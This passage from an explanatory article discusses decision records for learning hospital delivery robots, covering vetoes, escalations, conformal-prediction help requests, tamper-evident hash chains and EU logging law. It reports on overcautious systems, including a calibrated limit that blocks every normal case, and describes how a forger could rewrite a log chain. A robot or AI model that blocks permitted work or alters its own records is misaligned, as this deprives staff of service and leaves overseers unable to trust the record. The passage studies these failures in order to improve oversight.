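They also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. In that experiment, the complete system intercepted 97.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. The rate fell to 50.9 per cent without the first check, on whether the robot may use a skill at all, and to 56.7 per cent without the second, on the details of the request. A log entry containing only the word "blocked" would not show how much the robot depends on each check.

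The results were weaker once an action had started. The monitoring software detected 61.3 per cent of violations during execution, such as too much force or a person coming too close. This figure mostly reflects how the simulation was set up, because it decided at random whether the monitor would detect each violation. The probability of detection was preset to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the robot's surroundings, and these values average 0.6. When the researchers set all four to 1, detection rose to 96.4 per cent. The experiment is useful for studying what happens after a missed violation, but it provides little evidence about how many violations a real monitor would miss.

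The detection rate for people nearby was only 24.8 per cent because that check was switched off in three of the four kinds of surroundings. A hospital record must show when the check is off, or a reader might conclude that nobody was near the robot.

The misses are also a problem for the record. In 240,000 logged decisions, the researchers found no action that had reached the simulated robot without passing both of their framework's checks. The 17 unauthorised actions must therefore have passed both, so their entries would look like those of legitimate actions. A violation that the monitor missed would leave no alert. Finding either kind of mistake requires other evidence, such as the motion log or a witness's report.

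### How to read veto counts

Suppose the patient-distance rule slowed the hospital robot in 60 encounters in April and only 4 in June. The policy may have learned to slow down by itself. Somebody may have changed the 0.5 in the rule to 0.8, which raises the limit at 1.70 metres from 0.60 to 0.96 m/s. Or the hospital may have moved deliveries to the early morning, when few patients are in the corridors. Any of these could produce the same count, but the rest of the record can help tell them apart.

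| Reason for few vetoes | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| Good policy | The robot often met patients, and its proposed speeds were already low |
| Weak rule | The robot often met patients, and the rule approved speeds that staff consider too high |
| Untested conditions | The robot rarely came near a patient |

This comparison needs entries for approvals as well as vetoes, with the proposed action and the measured distance in both. Dividing vetoes by the number of times the robot came within, say, 2.5 metres of a patient would be more informative than dividing by all deliveries, which would make the rule look less active whenever the robot made more trips through empty corridors. In the physical trials, the second stage of Abaza and colleagues' guard had no forbidden proposals to block, so its success rate cannot be calculated from them.

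High counts need the same care. If the filter runs 50 times a second, the four-second encounter in the corridor adds 200 modified commands, although the robot met only one patient. The 39 activations of the exclusion guard came from 14 instructions. The simulated rules blocked 490 actions largely because the researchers had put an unauthorised action into half the trials. It is usually better to count separate encounters and report the size of each change. A correction from 0.61 to 0.60 m/s is hardly worth an engineer's time, but one from 1.20 to 0.60 m/s may be.

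When a rule has had nothing to block for months, waiting longer may not show whether it still works. The hospital could instead do what Abaza and colleagues did and send proposals known to be forbidden through the rule software while intercepting the commands to the wheels. The record should label these entries as tests so nobody later counts them as mistakes by the policy.

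## Recording an escalation or a refusal to act

After the closed-corridor rule blocked Room 20, the hospital robot asked the porters' desk where to go. It could also have driven to the corridor to see whether it was still closed, asked the nurse what she meant, or stayed in its bay. If the log gives all four responses the same label, such as "uncertain", a reader can't tell who was supposed to do what next.

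### Four events that look like hesitation

| Event | What happens | Who decides next | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | One component declines to decide | Another component of the robot | Two stored rooms have nearly equal scores, so the software tries the map |
| Looking again | The robot collects more evidence | The same component | The robot checks the corridor with its camera |
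| Clarification | The robot asks what an instruction meant | The robot, using the answer | "Which laboratory do you mean?" |
| Handover | The robot passes on the choice itself | A person or a larger model | The porter types "Room 12" |

Unlike those four, a refusal ends the decision cycle without an action. It may follow any of them, for example when the camera shows that the corridor is still closed and nobody answers at the porters' desk.

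Each type of event requires a different repair. If the memory often abstains, it may contain conflicting entries, and frequent second looks may mean that the map is out of date. If the robot keeps asking nurses what they meant, the hospital may need clearer room names. Frequent handovers suggest that the robot lacks some information or skill.

An abstention can also go unnoticed, because another check may settle the matter in less than a millisecond. A hospital that counted abstentions as requests for help would greatly overestimate how busy its staff were.

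### What to save about a request

The earlier entry for cycle 4118 recorded the handover in one line. A fuller version might look like this:

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Handover to a person |
| Trigger | Closed-corridor rule blocked Room 20 |
| Threshold | None; the robot asks after every block |
| Who was asked | Porter on duty, porters' desk |
| What the porter saw | "Room 20 is blocked. Where should the samples go?" |
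| Answer | "Room 12" |
| Delay | 81 seconds |
| Stored as memory | No |

The message to the porter helps explain the wrong answer. It left out the 23 recent deliveries to Room 20 and the fact that the closure mark was eleven days old. A porter who had seen either fact might have called the laboratory. If the record contained only the answer, the hospital would probably blame the porter and leave the message unchanged.

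It is useful to record how long each answer took because the situation can change while the robot waits, and because a slow answer may have a cause outside the robot. In three paired trials, Abaza and colleagues had both of their robots consult the same vision-language model (VLM) at once. The model averaged 13.8 seconds per answer, compared with 9.8 seconds in the other timed calls. In each pair, one robot's answer took about 7 or 8 seconds longer than the other's. The researchers could not identify the cause from their measurements, so it would help to also record how many other requests the model or person was handling.

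The last field shows whether an answer will affect later decisions. The Semantic Autonomy Stack stores an instruction as an association after at least three decisions, if at least 80 per cent of them led to the same place. At least one of those decisions must have come from an accepted VLM answer.

The researchers tested this rule on three instructions, with four decisions for each. The software stored the one that led to the same place all four times and rejected the other two, whose most common destinations came up three times and twice. But when the researchers replayed the decisions with three models and three random seeds each, the instruction with three matching decisions passed in eight of the nine combinations, so whether an answer was stored in memory depended partly on chance.

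If the hospital robot stored people's answers by a similar rule, it would stop asking after three mistaken replies of "Room 12", and the porters would lose the chance to correct the mistake.

### How a robot decides to ask

KnowNo, a method that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses *conformal prediction* to determine when a robot should ask for help. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of plausible answers. According to the summary in *CovNav* (2026), the robot asks for help when that set contains more than one option.

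To set the limit, developers collect N past cases with known right answers. For each case, they calculate

κ = 1 − p(right answer)

where p is the probability that the language model gave to the right answer. They choose a tolerated error rate, ε, and sort the values of κ from smallest to largest. The value at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, becomes the limit q. For a new instruction x, the set of plausible answers is

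C(x) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ 1 − q}

Suppose the hospital has 19 past cases and tolerates an error rate of 10 per cent. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the eighteenth smallest value. If q is 0.75, the set includes every room with a probability of at least 0.25.

For one instruction, the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to Room 20 and 0.15 to Room 12. Only Room 20 is in the set, so the robot drives there. For another instruction, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30. Both rooms are in the set, so the robot asks.

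On average, the set will contain the right room in at least 90 per cent of cases, provided the new cases resemble the past ones. The guarantee may therefore no longer apply once the laboratory has moved. It also doesn't cover the person's reply. If the set contains both rooms and the porter picks the wrong one, the case still counts towards the 90 per cent.

A robot could meet the same guarantee by putting every room in the set and asking every time, so later work has tried to reduce unnecessary questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets, and in its experiments the robot asked for help less often than with the comparison methods.

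KnowNo also assumed that the robot could carry out any plan it chose. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) dropped this assumption for a robot arm. The arm's learned policy proposes ten possible movements, and a second model predicts where each would lead. A VLM then describes the predicted results in words and estimates which of them fits the instruction, always with "none of the above" as an option.

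If the set contains a single movement, the arm carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to guide the arm and later learns from the correction. The two requests need different labels in a record, because a question suggests that the instruction was unclear, while a request for guidance suggests that the robot lacks a skill.

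A task may involve several decisions that depend on one another, so the researchers score each calibration task as one minus the lowest probability assigned to any of its right answers. If the right answers in a two-step task had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the score would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

They compared their method with two others on a physical arm. The figures show the average share of steps in which a person intervened.

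| Method | Placing a cup | Inserting a block |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction with questions | 6% | 5% |
| A person watches and takes over at will | 10% | 6% |
| The robot asks when several versions of the policy disagree | 16% | 26% |

The comparison counts a question as a single step, however long the person takes to answer, so it favours the method that asks questions. The researchers justify this by saying that answering is easier than guiding a robot arm.

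When Yuan and colleagues had the VLM reason step by step before giving the probabilities used as confidence scores, some versions of the system asked for clarification in almost every case. They recalibrate the limit after the arm learns from corrections, because its policy then proposes different movements. The log entry for a clarification request should therefore contain the probabilities, the limit and the calibration version.

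*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the limit by running whole tasks and checking whether the robot succeeds, instead of calibrating each action separately. An uncertain movement early in a task may be harmless, or it may put the robot in a position it can't recover from.

The size of the set of plausible answers can also determine when a robot needs to explore further before answering a question about its surroundings, as in later work by Ren and colleagues that *CovNav* describes. The same two plausible answers could make one robot ask a person and another look again with its camera, so the record has to state the response as well as the set.

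### Which condition made the robot stop

A single confidence score may not show what is wrong with an instruction. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, use three scores, each from 0 to 1. A language model judges how ambiguous the instruction is (a), how far it refers to things that are not on the map (h), and how far it contradicts the map (c), for example by mentioning a refrigerator in the bedroom. The total risk is

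R = 0.30a + 0.40h + 0.30c

The software then tests the following conditions from top to bottom and stops at the first that applies.

| Condition | Default values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or contradictory target | h > 0.80 or c > 0.85 | Reject |
| High ambiguity | a > 0.40 | Ask for clarification |
| Low total risk | R ≤ 0.30 | Execute |
| Medium total risk | 0.30 < R ≤ 0.70 | Ask for clarification |
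| High total risk | R > 0.70 | Reject |

The researchers explain the separate limits with an example. If h is 0.90 and the other scores are 0, R is only 0.36. That total alone would lead the software to ask for clarification, even though the target doesn't exist. The limit on h makes the software reject the instruction instead.

Suppose a nurse sends the hospital robot to a scanner room that the building doesn't have. The log entry "R = 0.36, rejected" would look like a software fault, because 0.36 is in the range for clarification. If the entry also includes the condition "missing or contradictory target", the reader knows to check whether the room exists.

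Requests for clarification are just as easy to misread. With a = 0.50 and the other scores at 0, R is 0.15, which would normally allow the robot to go. The robot still asks, because of the ambiguity limit, and the nurse only has to say which room she means. With a = 0.20, h = 0.50 and c = 0.20, R is 0.32, which is high enough to trigger the question. The most likely problem in this case is a place missing from the map, so repeating the instruction more clearly may not help.

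With the default values, the condition for high total risk can never apply, because an instruction that passes the separate limits has a total of at most 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.695. Every rejection by this rule therefore comes from one high score, either for a missing target or for a contradiction. Someone who saw only the word "rejected" might wrongly assume that the total risk was too high.

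The planning software can also ask for clarification or reject an instruction after the rule has approved it, so the entry has to name the component that escalated or refused as well as the condition that triggered it.

The method was better at catching some bad instructions but held back more good ones. The test used 206 written instructions for one apartment map, without a physical robot. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

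| Kind of instruction | Three-score rule | Plain language-model planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, asked for clarification | 36 of 41 | 32 of 41 |
| Contradicts the map, rejected | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Target missing, rejected | 33 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Valid, but not approved for execution | 20 of 95 | 5 of 95 |

Overall, Sobczak and colleagues' system made the right decision 173 times and the plain planner 175 times. Their system produced a fully correct plan for only 26 of the 61 valid multi-step instructions, while the plain planner did so for 49. The new rule may still be better where a wrong trip causes more trouble than a question, but the hospital would need its own data on how much trouble each causes.

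### CoreSense: checking the evidence before acting

The methods so far depend on scores for the model's options or for the instruction. Li's CoreSense instead checks the evidence behind a proposed action. It writes each piece of that evidence as

b = (c, v, s, t, σ, w, π)

Each claim has the seven parts described earlier: subject, value, source, time, scope, weight, and a pointer to the claim's origin. Two claims conflict if they have the same subject and overlapping scopes but incompatible values, such as "open" and "closed" for the same corridor.

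The software applies four checks in a fixed order:

1. **Scope.** The claim must apply to the present task and object. A mark on another floor's corridor has no bearing on this trip.
2. **Source.** A current observation from an authoritative source can settle an older disagreement. A claim that a model has inferred can't silently replace conflicting observations or past records.
3. **Time.** The claim must still be valid.
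4. **Contradiction and support.** The remaining claims must not conflict, and there must be enough support for the proposed action.

CoreSense then recommends one of four responses: *proceed* if the evidence supports the action and contains no conflict, *re-observe* if the evidence is out of date or incomplete, and *abstain* or *escalate* if a conflict with serious consequences is unresolved. The paper doesn't give the exact rule for choosing between *abstain* and *escalate*.

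In the hospital, the cleaner marked the corridor as closed on 3 May. If the robot's camera shows an open corridor on 14 May, and the hospital treats the camera as authoritative, the newer observation settles the conflict. If the only evidence for an open corridor is a VLM's inference, the conflict remains. If there is no other evidence and the mark is too old to rely on, the robot should look again.

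Li uses two measures to evaluate these decisions. An *unsafe proceed* occurs when the software lets the robot act when it should have held back. *Overblocking* occurs when the software holds the robot back in a normal case. Both measures are needed because a robot that never moves has no unsafe proceeds.

| Test | Unsafe proceeds | Overblocking |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed cable-handling cases, without the checks | 20% | 0% |
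| The same cases, with the checks | 0% | 0% |
| Labelled robot episodes, without the checks | 40% | 20% |
| The same episodes, with the checks | 0% | 0% |
| Raw robot video, confidence limit fixed at 0.80 | 30% | 60% |
| Raw robot video, calibrated limit of 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Robot-arm telemetry, protective stops | 0% | 36.1% |
| Robot-arm telemetry, loss of grip | 16.7% | 69.7% |

The perfect results came from tests that gave the software information a working robot might not have. People had already marked each of the labelled episodes as normal or faulty. Li then gave 20 of the 40 faulty episodes a false claim that everything was normal, and the checks caught all 20. This is good evidence that the rules work as written, but it doesn't show that a robot could recognise a fault with its own sensors.

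The raw-video test came closer to that problem. Amazon Nova Lite, a vision-language model, received still frames from 20 normal and 20 faulty episodes and classified 22 of the 40 correctly, little better than chance. Li then let the system examine a second camera view and proceed only if the model judged both views normal and its confidence reached 0.80. It proceeded in 14 cases, six of which were faulty.

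Li used 40 other episodes to find a safer limit, choosing the lowest one that kept unsafe proceeds to 5 per cent or less. That limit, 0.95, blocked all 20 normal episodes in that group and every normal episode in the final test. The model's stated confidence did not separate normal episodes from faulty ones well enough, so the calibration could make the system safe only by preventing it from acting.

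Measurements from the robot arm were more useful for detecting protective stops, in which the arm halts itself. Li trained a detector for these stops on motor currents, speeds and temperatures from a UR3 arm. It blocked every faulty case and allowed about 64 per cent of the normal ones. The same approach failed for loss of grip, letting through one faulty case in six and blocking most normal ones. A hospital would therefore have to test such a detector separately for each fault it was meant to catch.

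In a further test with simulated sensors, a combination of visual and physical signals allowed every safe case but also let through 14 of 300 faults (4.7 per cent). That is just below Li's 5 per cent limit, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.7 per cent, so the true rate could be above the limit.

CoreSense is a single-author preprint, and none of its tests commanded a robot. Li also did not test what people or control software would do after an escalation. Li counts a faulty case as safe once the system declines to proceed, even if the system would then message a porter who gives the wrong answer.

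### What happened to 104 escalations

The physical trials of the Semantic Autonomy Stack show what happened after handovers to a VLM. The VLM received 104 decisions, 39 of which came from instructions with an exclusion, such as "not Room 12".

| Result | Instructions with an exclusion | All other escalations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted destination | 13 | 55 | 68 |
| Request for clarification | 22 | 0 | 22 |
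| Error, no usable result | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 39 | 65 | 104 |

The system never asked for clarification about an instruction without an exclusion, although at least one such instruction required it. According to the researchers' answer key, two of the 28 instructions in the sealed test required clarification. The VLM chose a destination for one, and the fixed checks chose a destination for the other, the request for the "H sign".

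The VLM received 23 of the sealed instructions and produced 20 accepted destinations, seven of which were wrong according to the key. One independent evaluator, who did not know the system's answers, judged a few destinations differently, but his verdicts lowered the system's total score only from 17 to 16 out of 28.

Each of the 22 requests for clarification ended its run, so the record contains no replies from people. It can't show whether the questions would have led the robots to the right places.

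### Why an unreadable answer is not caution

In the 14 errors, the system failed to get a usable answer, so they should not count as requests for help. One common cause is a *parsing failure*, where the software can't extract the place number from the VLM's reply. The robot then stays where it is, just as it would if the VLM had found the instruction unclear.

Three of the 28 sealed instructions ended this way. The system never asked for clarification, even for the two instructions that needed it, but logging these three outcomes as clarification requests would have made it appear to have asked three times.

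Abaza and colleagues replayed 68 of the recorded decisions three times each, and the original model gave 23 unreadable replies out of 204. Misplaced backslashes caused 13 of the failures, nine replies were cut short, and one had another fault. A person could still find a place number in 14 of the 23. In those cases the model had chosen a destination, and only a formatting mistake would have kept the robot from going there. Improving the software that reads the replies could turn these apparent refusals into trips.

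Combining unreadable replies with explicit answers of "no destination" also distorts comparisons between models. In the same replays, the original model, qwen3.5:4b, explicitly returned no destination 21 times and gave 23 unreadable replies. Another model, gemma4:e2b, explicitly returned no destination 10 times and gave no unreadable replies. If a log combined both results, the counts would be 44 and 10, and the original model would seem more than four times as cautious, although the ratio of explicit answers is about two to one.

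The same mistake can make a system look better at recognising unclear instructions. In an offline comparison, the researchers gave the full system six instructions that needed clarification, three times each.

| Result | Times |
|---|---|
| Explicit request for clarification | 8 |
| Destination chosen | 7 |
| Unreadable or failed answer | 3 |

The system responded correctly in 8 of the 18 attempts. Counting the failures as caution would raise this to 11.

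A failed answer can affect what the robot learns. The Semantic Autonomy Stack counts decisions without a destination when it calculates how consistent an instruction's results have been. If three answers name the same place and the fourth is unreadable, the consistency is 75 per cent, which is below the 80 per cent needed for storage. A reader who didn't know about the formatting fault might think the model had named a different place.

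Keeping the robot still is sensible when an answer can't be parsed. CoreSense does this by assigning zero confidence after three failed attempts, which happened in 2 of its 80 requests to examine a camera view. But the log entry should read "no usable answer" rather than "uncertain", and include the original reply, the parser's error message and the number of attempts.

### How well people answer repeated requests

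Handing a decision to a person improves it only if the person understands the question and has time to think. There is little direct evidence on whether people's answers get worse as requests become more frequent. Most findings concern people's workload, their willingness to help, or how their interventions affect the task.

More human involvement doesn't always help. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes work by Robinson and colleagues (2022), who compared human-robot search-and-rescue teams with fully autonomous ones. Operators helped by sending robots to areas not yet covered or guiding them over difficult ground. Other interventions were unnecessary or made things worse.

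In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), a robot made 216 requests for help, nine to each participant, and got help in most cases. Two participants declined to push a stuck robot because of the effort, and other requests failed because people had not fully understood them. If the log recorded only "no help received", the operator could not tell whether to change the wording or stop asking people to push.

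How people respond to nine requests in a study is also a poor guide to how a porter will respond to the dozens they may get in a shift. *Help, Anyone?* (2016) pointed out that many studies assume a robot needs help only once, and set out to examine whether people would help the same robot repeatedly.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) had participants supervise robots with no alerts, with alerts triggered by a fixed threshold, or with alerts from a learned policy. The learned policy sent fewer alerts than the threshold, and a larger share of them succeeded. Participants also reported the lowest workload with the learned policy. This suggests that better timing can reduce the burden on supervisors, but it doesn't prove that their answers are more accurate.

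A hospital could use its own records to check how accurate the porters' answers are. For every request, it could save the number of questions the porters' desk received in the previous hour, the delay, and whether the laboratory later confirmed the destination. If wrong answers cluster in the busiest hours, the hospital could add staff or have the robot ask less often. It could also send a few questions with known answers, label them as tests in the record, and keep the robot in its bay while the porter replies.

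## Keeping records: tamper evidence, versions, retention and law

The record of cycle 4118, in which the hospital robot took samples to the wrong room, could embarrass the porter, the hospital and the manufacturer. Any of them might want to change it, so a reader needs a way to tell whether anyone has done so since the robot wrote it.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

One protection is *append-only* storage, which lets software add entries but not edit or delete them. This prevents accidental changes and stops most users from tampering with the log, but an administrator who controls the storage device can usually replace the whole file.

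A *hash chain* makes such a replacement easier to detect. The recorder uses a hash function, H, to calculate each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

In a toy version that can be worked by hand, each entry contains only a room number. H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the room number, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 1, so a first entry of Room 8 gives 31 × 1 + 8 = 39.

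| Entry | Original room | Stored fingerprint | Room after tampering | Correct fingerprint after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 39 | 8 | 39 |
| 2 | 12 | 57 | 20 | 65 |
| 3 | 5 | 26 | 5 | 80 |

Somebody changes the room in entry 2 from 12 to 20. A checking program recalculates the entry's fingerprint and gets 65, but the file contains 57. If the forger also replaces 57 with 65, the check fails at entry 3, where the program gets 80 but the file contains 26.

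The forger can fix that too by recalculating every later fingerprint, which takes very little time because H is not secret. The chain therefore protects the record only if somebody outside the forger's control holds a copy of a later fingerprint. If the hospital sends its latest fingerprint to an independent archive every night, the archive's 26 will not match the forger's 80. The forger can still rewrite entries made since the last copy.

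The archive should also store the number of entries. If entry 3 were deleted, the first two would still form a valid chain, so checking the file alone would not reveal the deletion.

In the toy version, Room 109 would give entry 2 the same fingerprint as Room 12, so a forger could replace one room number with the other undetected. Real systems use much stronger functions. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit fingerprints, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs that share one.

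### What an intact chain leaves open

An entry in an intact chain may still have been wrong when the robot wrote it. If the porter typed "Room 21" and the software stored "Room 12", the chain would preserve the error.

The chain also doesn't show that the robot recorded everything. If the software crashes after choosing a room but before writing the entry, the next entry links to the last one in the file, and the chain has no gap. A separate program could issue a running number at the start of each decision cycle, so that a missing number would reveal a lost entry. If the software never requested a number, an engineer would need other evidence, such as a trip in the motion log with no matching decision.

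False entries can affect the robot's behaviour as well as the record. The consolidation method by Qin and colleagues treats its event log as accurate, so anyone who can add false events can change what the robot learns. Twenty false reports of broken glass cups could lower its confidence in a grip that works. The researchers suggest signing each event where it originates, which would help show which component produced it, but wrong readings from a faulty gripper sensor would be signed too.

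### A record needs the versions it refers to

The entry for cycle 4118 lists memory version 31 and rules version 12. Those numbers are useful only if somebody can still find both versions. One archived copy of each release is enough for fixed software, but a robot that keeps learning may change its memory dozens of times between releases.

The hospital could keep a full copy of the robot's memory after every change. If the memory takes up 2 megabytes and changes 40 times a day, the copies will fill about 29 gigabytes a year. Or it could keep one copy and a list of later changes, from which a program can rebuild any version. At one kilobyte per change, the list would grow by only 15 megabytes a year, but losing one change could make every later version wrong.

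Learned policies take more space. If the robot retrains a 2-gigabyte policy every night, a year of copies takes 730 gigabytes. When the robot uses a VLM on another company's servers, the hospital may be able to record only the model's name and version, and the company may later withdraw that model.

The versions also have to come from the same moment. Suppose memory entry 417 stores the laboratory as place 14 on the map, and after a renovation the hospital reassigns number 14 to a linen store. A reader who combined the old memory with the new map would wrongly conclude that the robot had meant to deliver blood samples to the linen store.

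### A certificate for a robot that keeps learning

Hospitals, insurers and auditors want to know that the robot in use is the one they approved. Software can check this by hashing the approved parts and comparing the result with the hash on the certificate. If the hash covered everything the robot had learned, the robot would need a new certificate every time it learned something.

Qin and colleagues avoid this by separating the robot's certified identity from its learned facts. They calculate the identity hash from a *manifest*, a list of seven fixed fields, one of which represents the robot's registered capabilities. The manifest excludes the table of learned facts. In one test, the hash stayed the same after the software processed 100 events and added a fact to the table. The hash did change when the researchers changed the capabilities field.

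The first result follows from the design, since changing data that isn't included in a hash can't change the hash. It is useful evidence that the software does what the researchers intended, but it is no evidence that the robot still behaves as it did when somebody approved it.

In their own simulation, the planner that consulted learned facts attempted only 544 of 1,000 grasps on average, while the one without memory attempted them all. False or outdated facts could also change the first planner's choices, and the hash would be the same in either case.

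The researchers accept that a robot should behave differently after a year of experience. As a safeguard, learned facts only inform the planner, and every action the planner proposes must still pass a check against the robot's rules. A certificate can therefore cover the limits on the robot's behaviour, but not its choices within them.

That may be enough for grip force. If a certified rule caps the force at 30 newtons, and tests found no danger below that, whether the robot has learned to use 25 or 27 matters little for safety. It is not enough for destinations, because the rules may approve both Room 12 and Room 20, and the robot can learn the wrong one without any change to its hash. Such a certificate is about as reliable as the tests behind its limits, so it should state those limits.

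Each decision record could include two hashes, one for the certified parts and one for the learned facts at that moment. A reader could then see that the certificate was still valid and that the robot's knowledge had changed since the last inspection. Qin and colleagues also advise operators to monitor how the facts change over long-term use.

### Sampling and overwriting

Decision records take up much less space than camera images. The following figures assume a robot that works around the clock, makes 2,000 decisions a day, and produces 5-kilobyte entries and 200-kilobyte images.

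| Data | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records | 10 megabytes | 3.7 gigabytes |
| One image every ten seconds | 1.7 gigabytes | 631 gigabytes |
| Ten images a second | 173 gigabytes | 63 terabytes |

At the intervals suggested in the draft ethical black box standard, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 metres between images and 2 metres between sensor readings. The patient in the earlier example stepped out 1.70 metres ahead of the robot, so a robot that failed to slow down could have reached her between two readings. Fixed intervals work well for logging battery levels but poorly for logging vetoes, which can happen between readings.

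The robot could instead hold the last 30 seconds of images in a temporary buffer and save them only when a rule blocks an action, the robot asks for help or something hits it. At ten images a second, each event would take 60 megabytes. But somebody has to choose the triggers in advance. The delivery to Room 12 involved no collision, so the robot would save its images of the wrong door only if a missing laboratory sign was also a trigger.

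When storage is full, recorders commonly overwrite the oldest data, so a fault that rapidly produces entries can erase important older records. A robot that gets stuck at a door and writes 20 entries a second will produce 72,000 in an hour, as many as it normally writes in 36 days. Reserving separate space for vetoes, escalations and collisions would protect those records, as would a command that locks the relevant entries after an incident.

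Deleting old entries does not break the hash chain if the recorder keeps the fingerprint of the last deleted entry, because a checking program can start from there. In the design by Qin and colleagues, however, deleting old events can also lower the number of observations behind a learned fact and the robot's confidence in that fact, so a storage setting could affect how the robot acts.

### People in the record

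In their 2020 paper on robot accidents, Winfield and colleagues list violations of privacy and dignity among the harms that social robots can cause. A recorder meant for investigating harm can also cause these violations. In a home, a month of entries such as "resident not in bed, 03:12" would reveal a lot about somebody's health, even without images. In a hospital, the name of a destination alone may suggest a patient's illness.

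The simplest way to protect patients' privacy is to record less. To check the patient-distance rule, an engineer needs the distance, the sensor and the time, but not the patient's face. If an image is necessary, the hospital can store it separately, put only its fingerprint in the chain and delete the image after a few weeks. The chain remains valid, but once the image is deleted, nobody can check whether the robot misread the scene.

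Fingerprints protect short or predictable text less well because the text can be guessed. For example, someone with a list of the ward's patients could hash every name and look for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, store that number separately, and delete it along with the text.

How the hospital uses the records also matters. In aviation, according to Winfield and colleagues, investigators of major accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. This encourages people to speak openly. If the hospital disciplined the porter over cycle 4118, other porters might stop answering the robot's questions.

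### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets logging duties for systems it classes as *high-risk* and divides those duties between the *provider*, usually the developer, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

The European Commission's *Article 12*, which gives the text of the law, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system after sale and during use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

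Article 12 therefore requires the manufacturer to record events, but not reasons, such as why the robot preferred one room to another. Both "arrived at Room 12, 10:47:52" and "closed-corridor rule blocked Room 20" describe events. The second is more useful for identifying risks, so a careful manufacturer would probably include it.

*Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), Springlex's copy of the legal text, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. activeMind.legal quotes the matching duty for deployers in Article 26. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also notify affected workers and their representatives when they use a high-risk system in the workplace.

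The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text, gives as reasons late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses on the Act's own list, which includes biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The Omnibus also confirms that data-protection law still applies to personal data in these systems.

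### The EU Machinery Regulation

A delivery robot is first of all a machine, so Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery probably matters more to its manufacturer. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Its safety requirements, in Annex III, include two logging rules with different retention periods.

A general rule for control systems requires a tracing log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on sale or into use. The log must remain available for five years after each upload.

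The other covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These machines must be able to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year after collection. In both cases, the records serve only to show that the machine meets Annex III, in response to a reasoned request from a national authority.

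The phrase "decision-making process" suggests that the record should contain more than a list of events. For the patient-distance rule, it could reasonably include the measured distance, the proposed speed and the permitted speed. But Annex III does not list required fields, so two manufacturers could keep very different records. Annex III's recording requirement also does not clearly cover the memory that paired the laboratory with a room, because choosing a delivery address is not normally a safety function. A late blood sample can harm a patient, but the delay would cause that harm, not the machine's movement.

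Because the retention periods differ, after two years the manufacturer must still be able to show which version of the safety software ran on a certain day, but may have deleted the records of the decisions that software made. The five-year rule also covers only a log of versions, not a working copy of each one.

Annex III also forbids a machine and its operators from changing the machine's settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. This is a better test than checking whether the identity hash of Qin and colleagues has changed, because a newly learned grip force might leave the hash the same but could shatter a glass near somebody's hand.

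The regulation also requires the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. The machine must be able to identify, at any time, the installed software it needs to operate safely. A hash chain could help with the first requirement, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a method.

The section on ergonomics contains the clearest requirement to give a reason. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, for example "what it is going to do and why". A screen that displays "Going to Room 12 because Room 20 is closed" might satisfy this. But the requirement concerns communication with the operator, so the message could disappear from the screen without being recorded.

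### How the two laws fit together

Before the Omnibus, high-risk AI in a machine would have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to a different list in the AI Act, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk only because of its role in machinery. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

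The Machinery Regulation will bring back similar duties. The European Commission has to add requirements to the regulation's Annex III that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 and 19, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adopts them, manufacturers can't know exactly which events their robots will have to log.

Article 26 is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must reflect, so the six-month duty may apply again to the robot's manufacturer without a matching duty for the hospital that uses it. This could matter if the logs are stored on the hospital's server, where the manufacturer may not control them.

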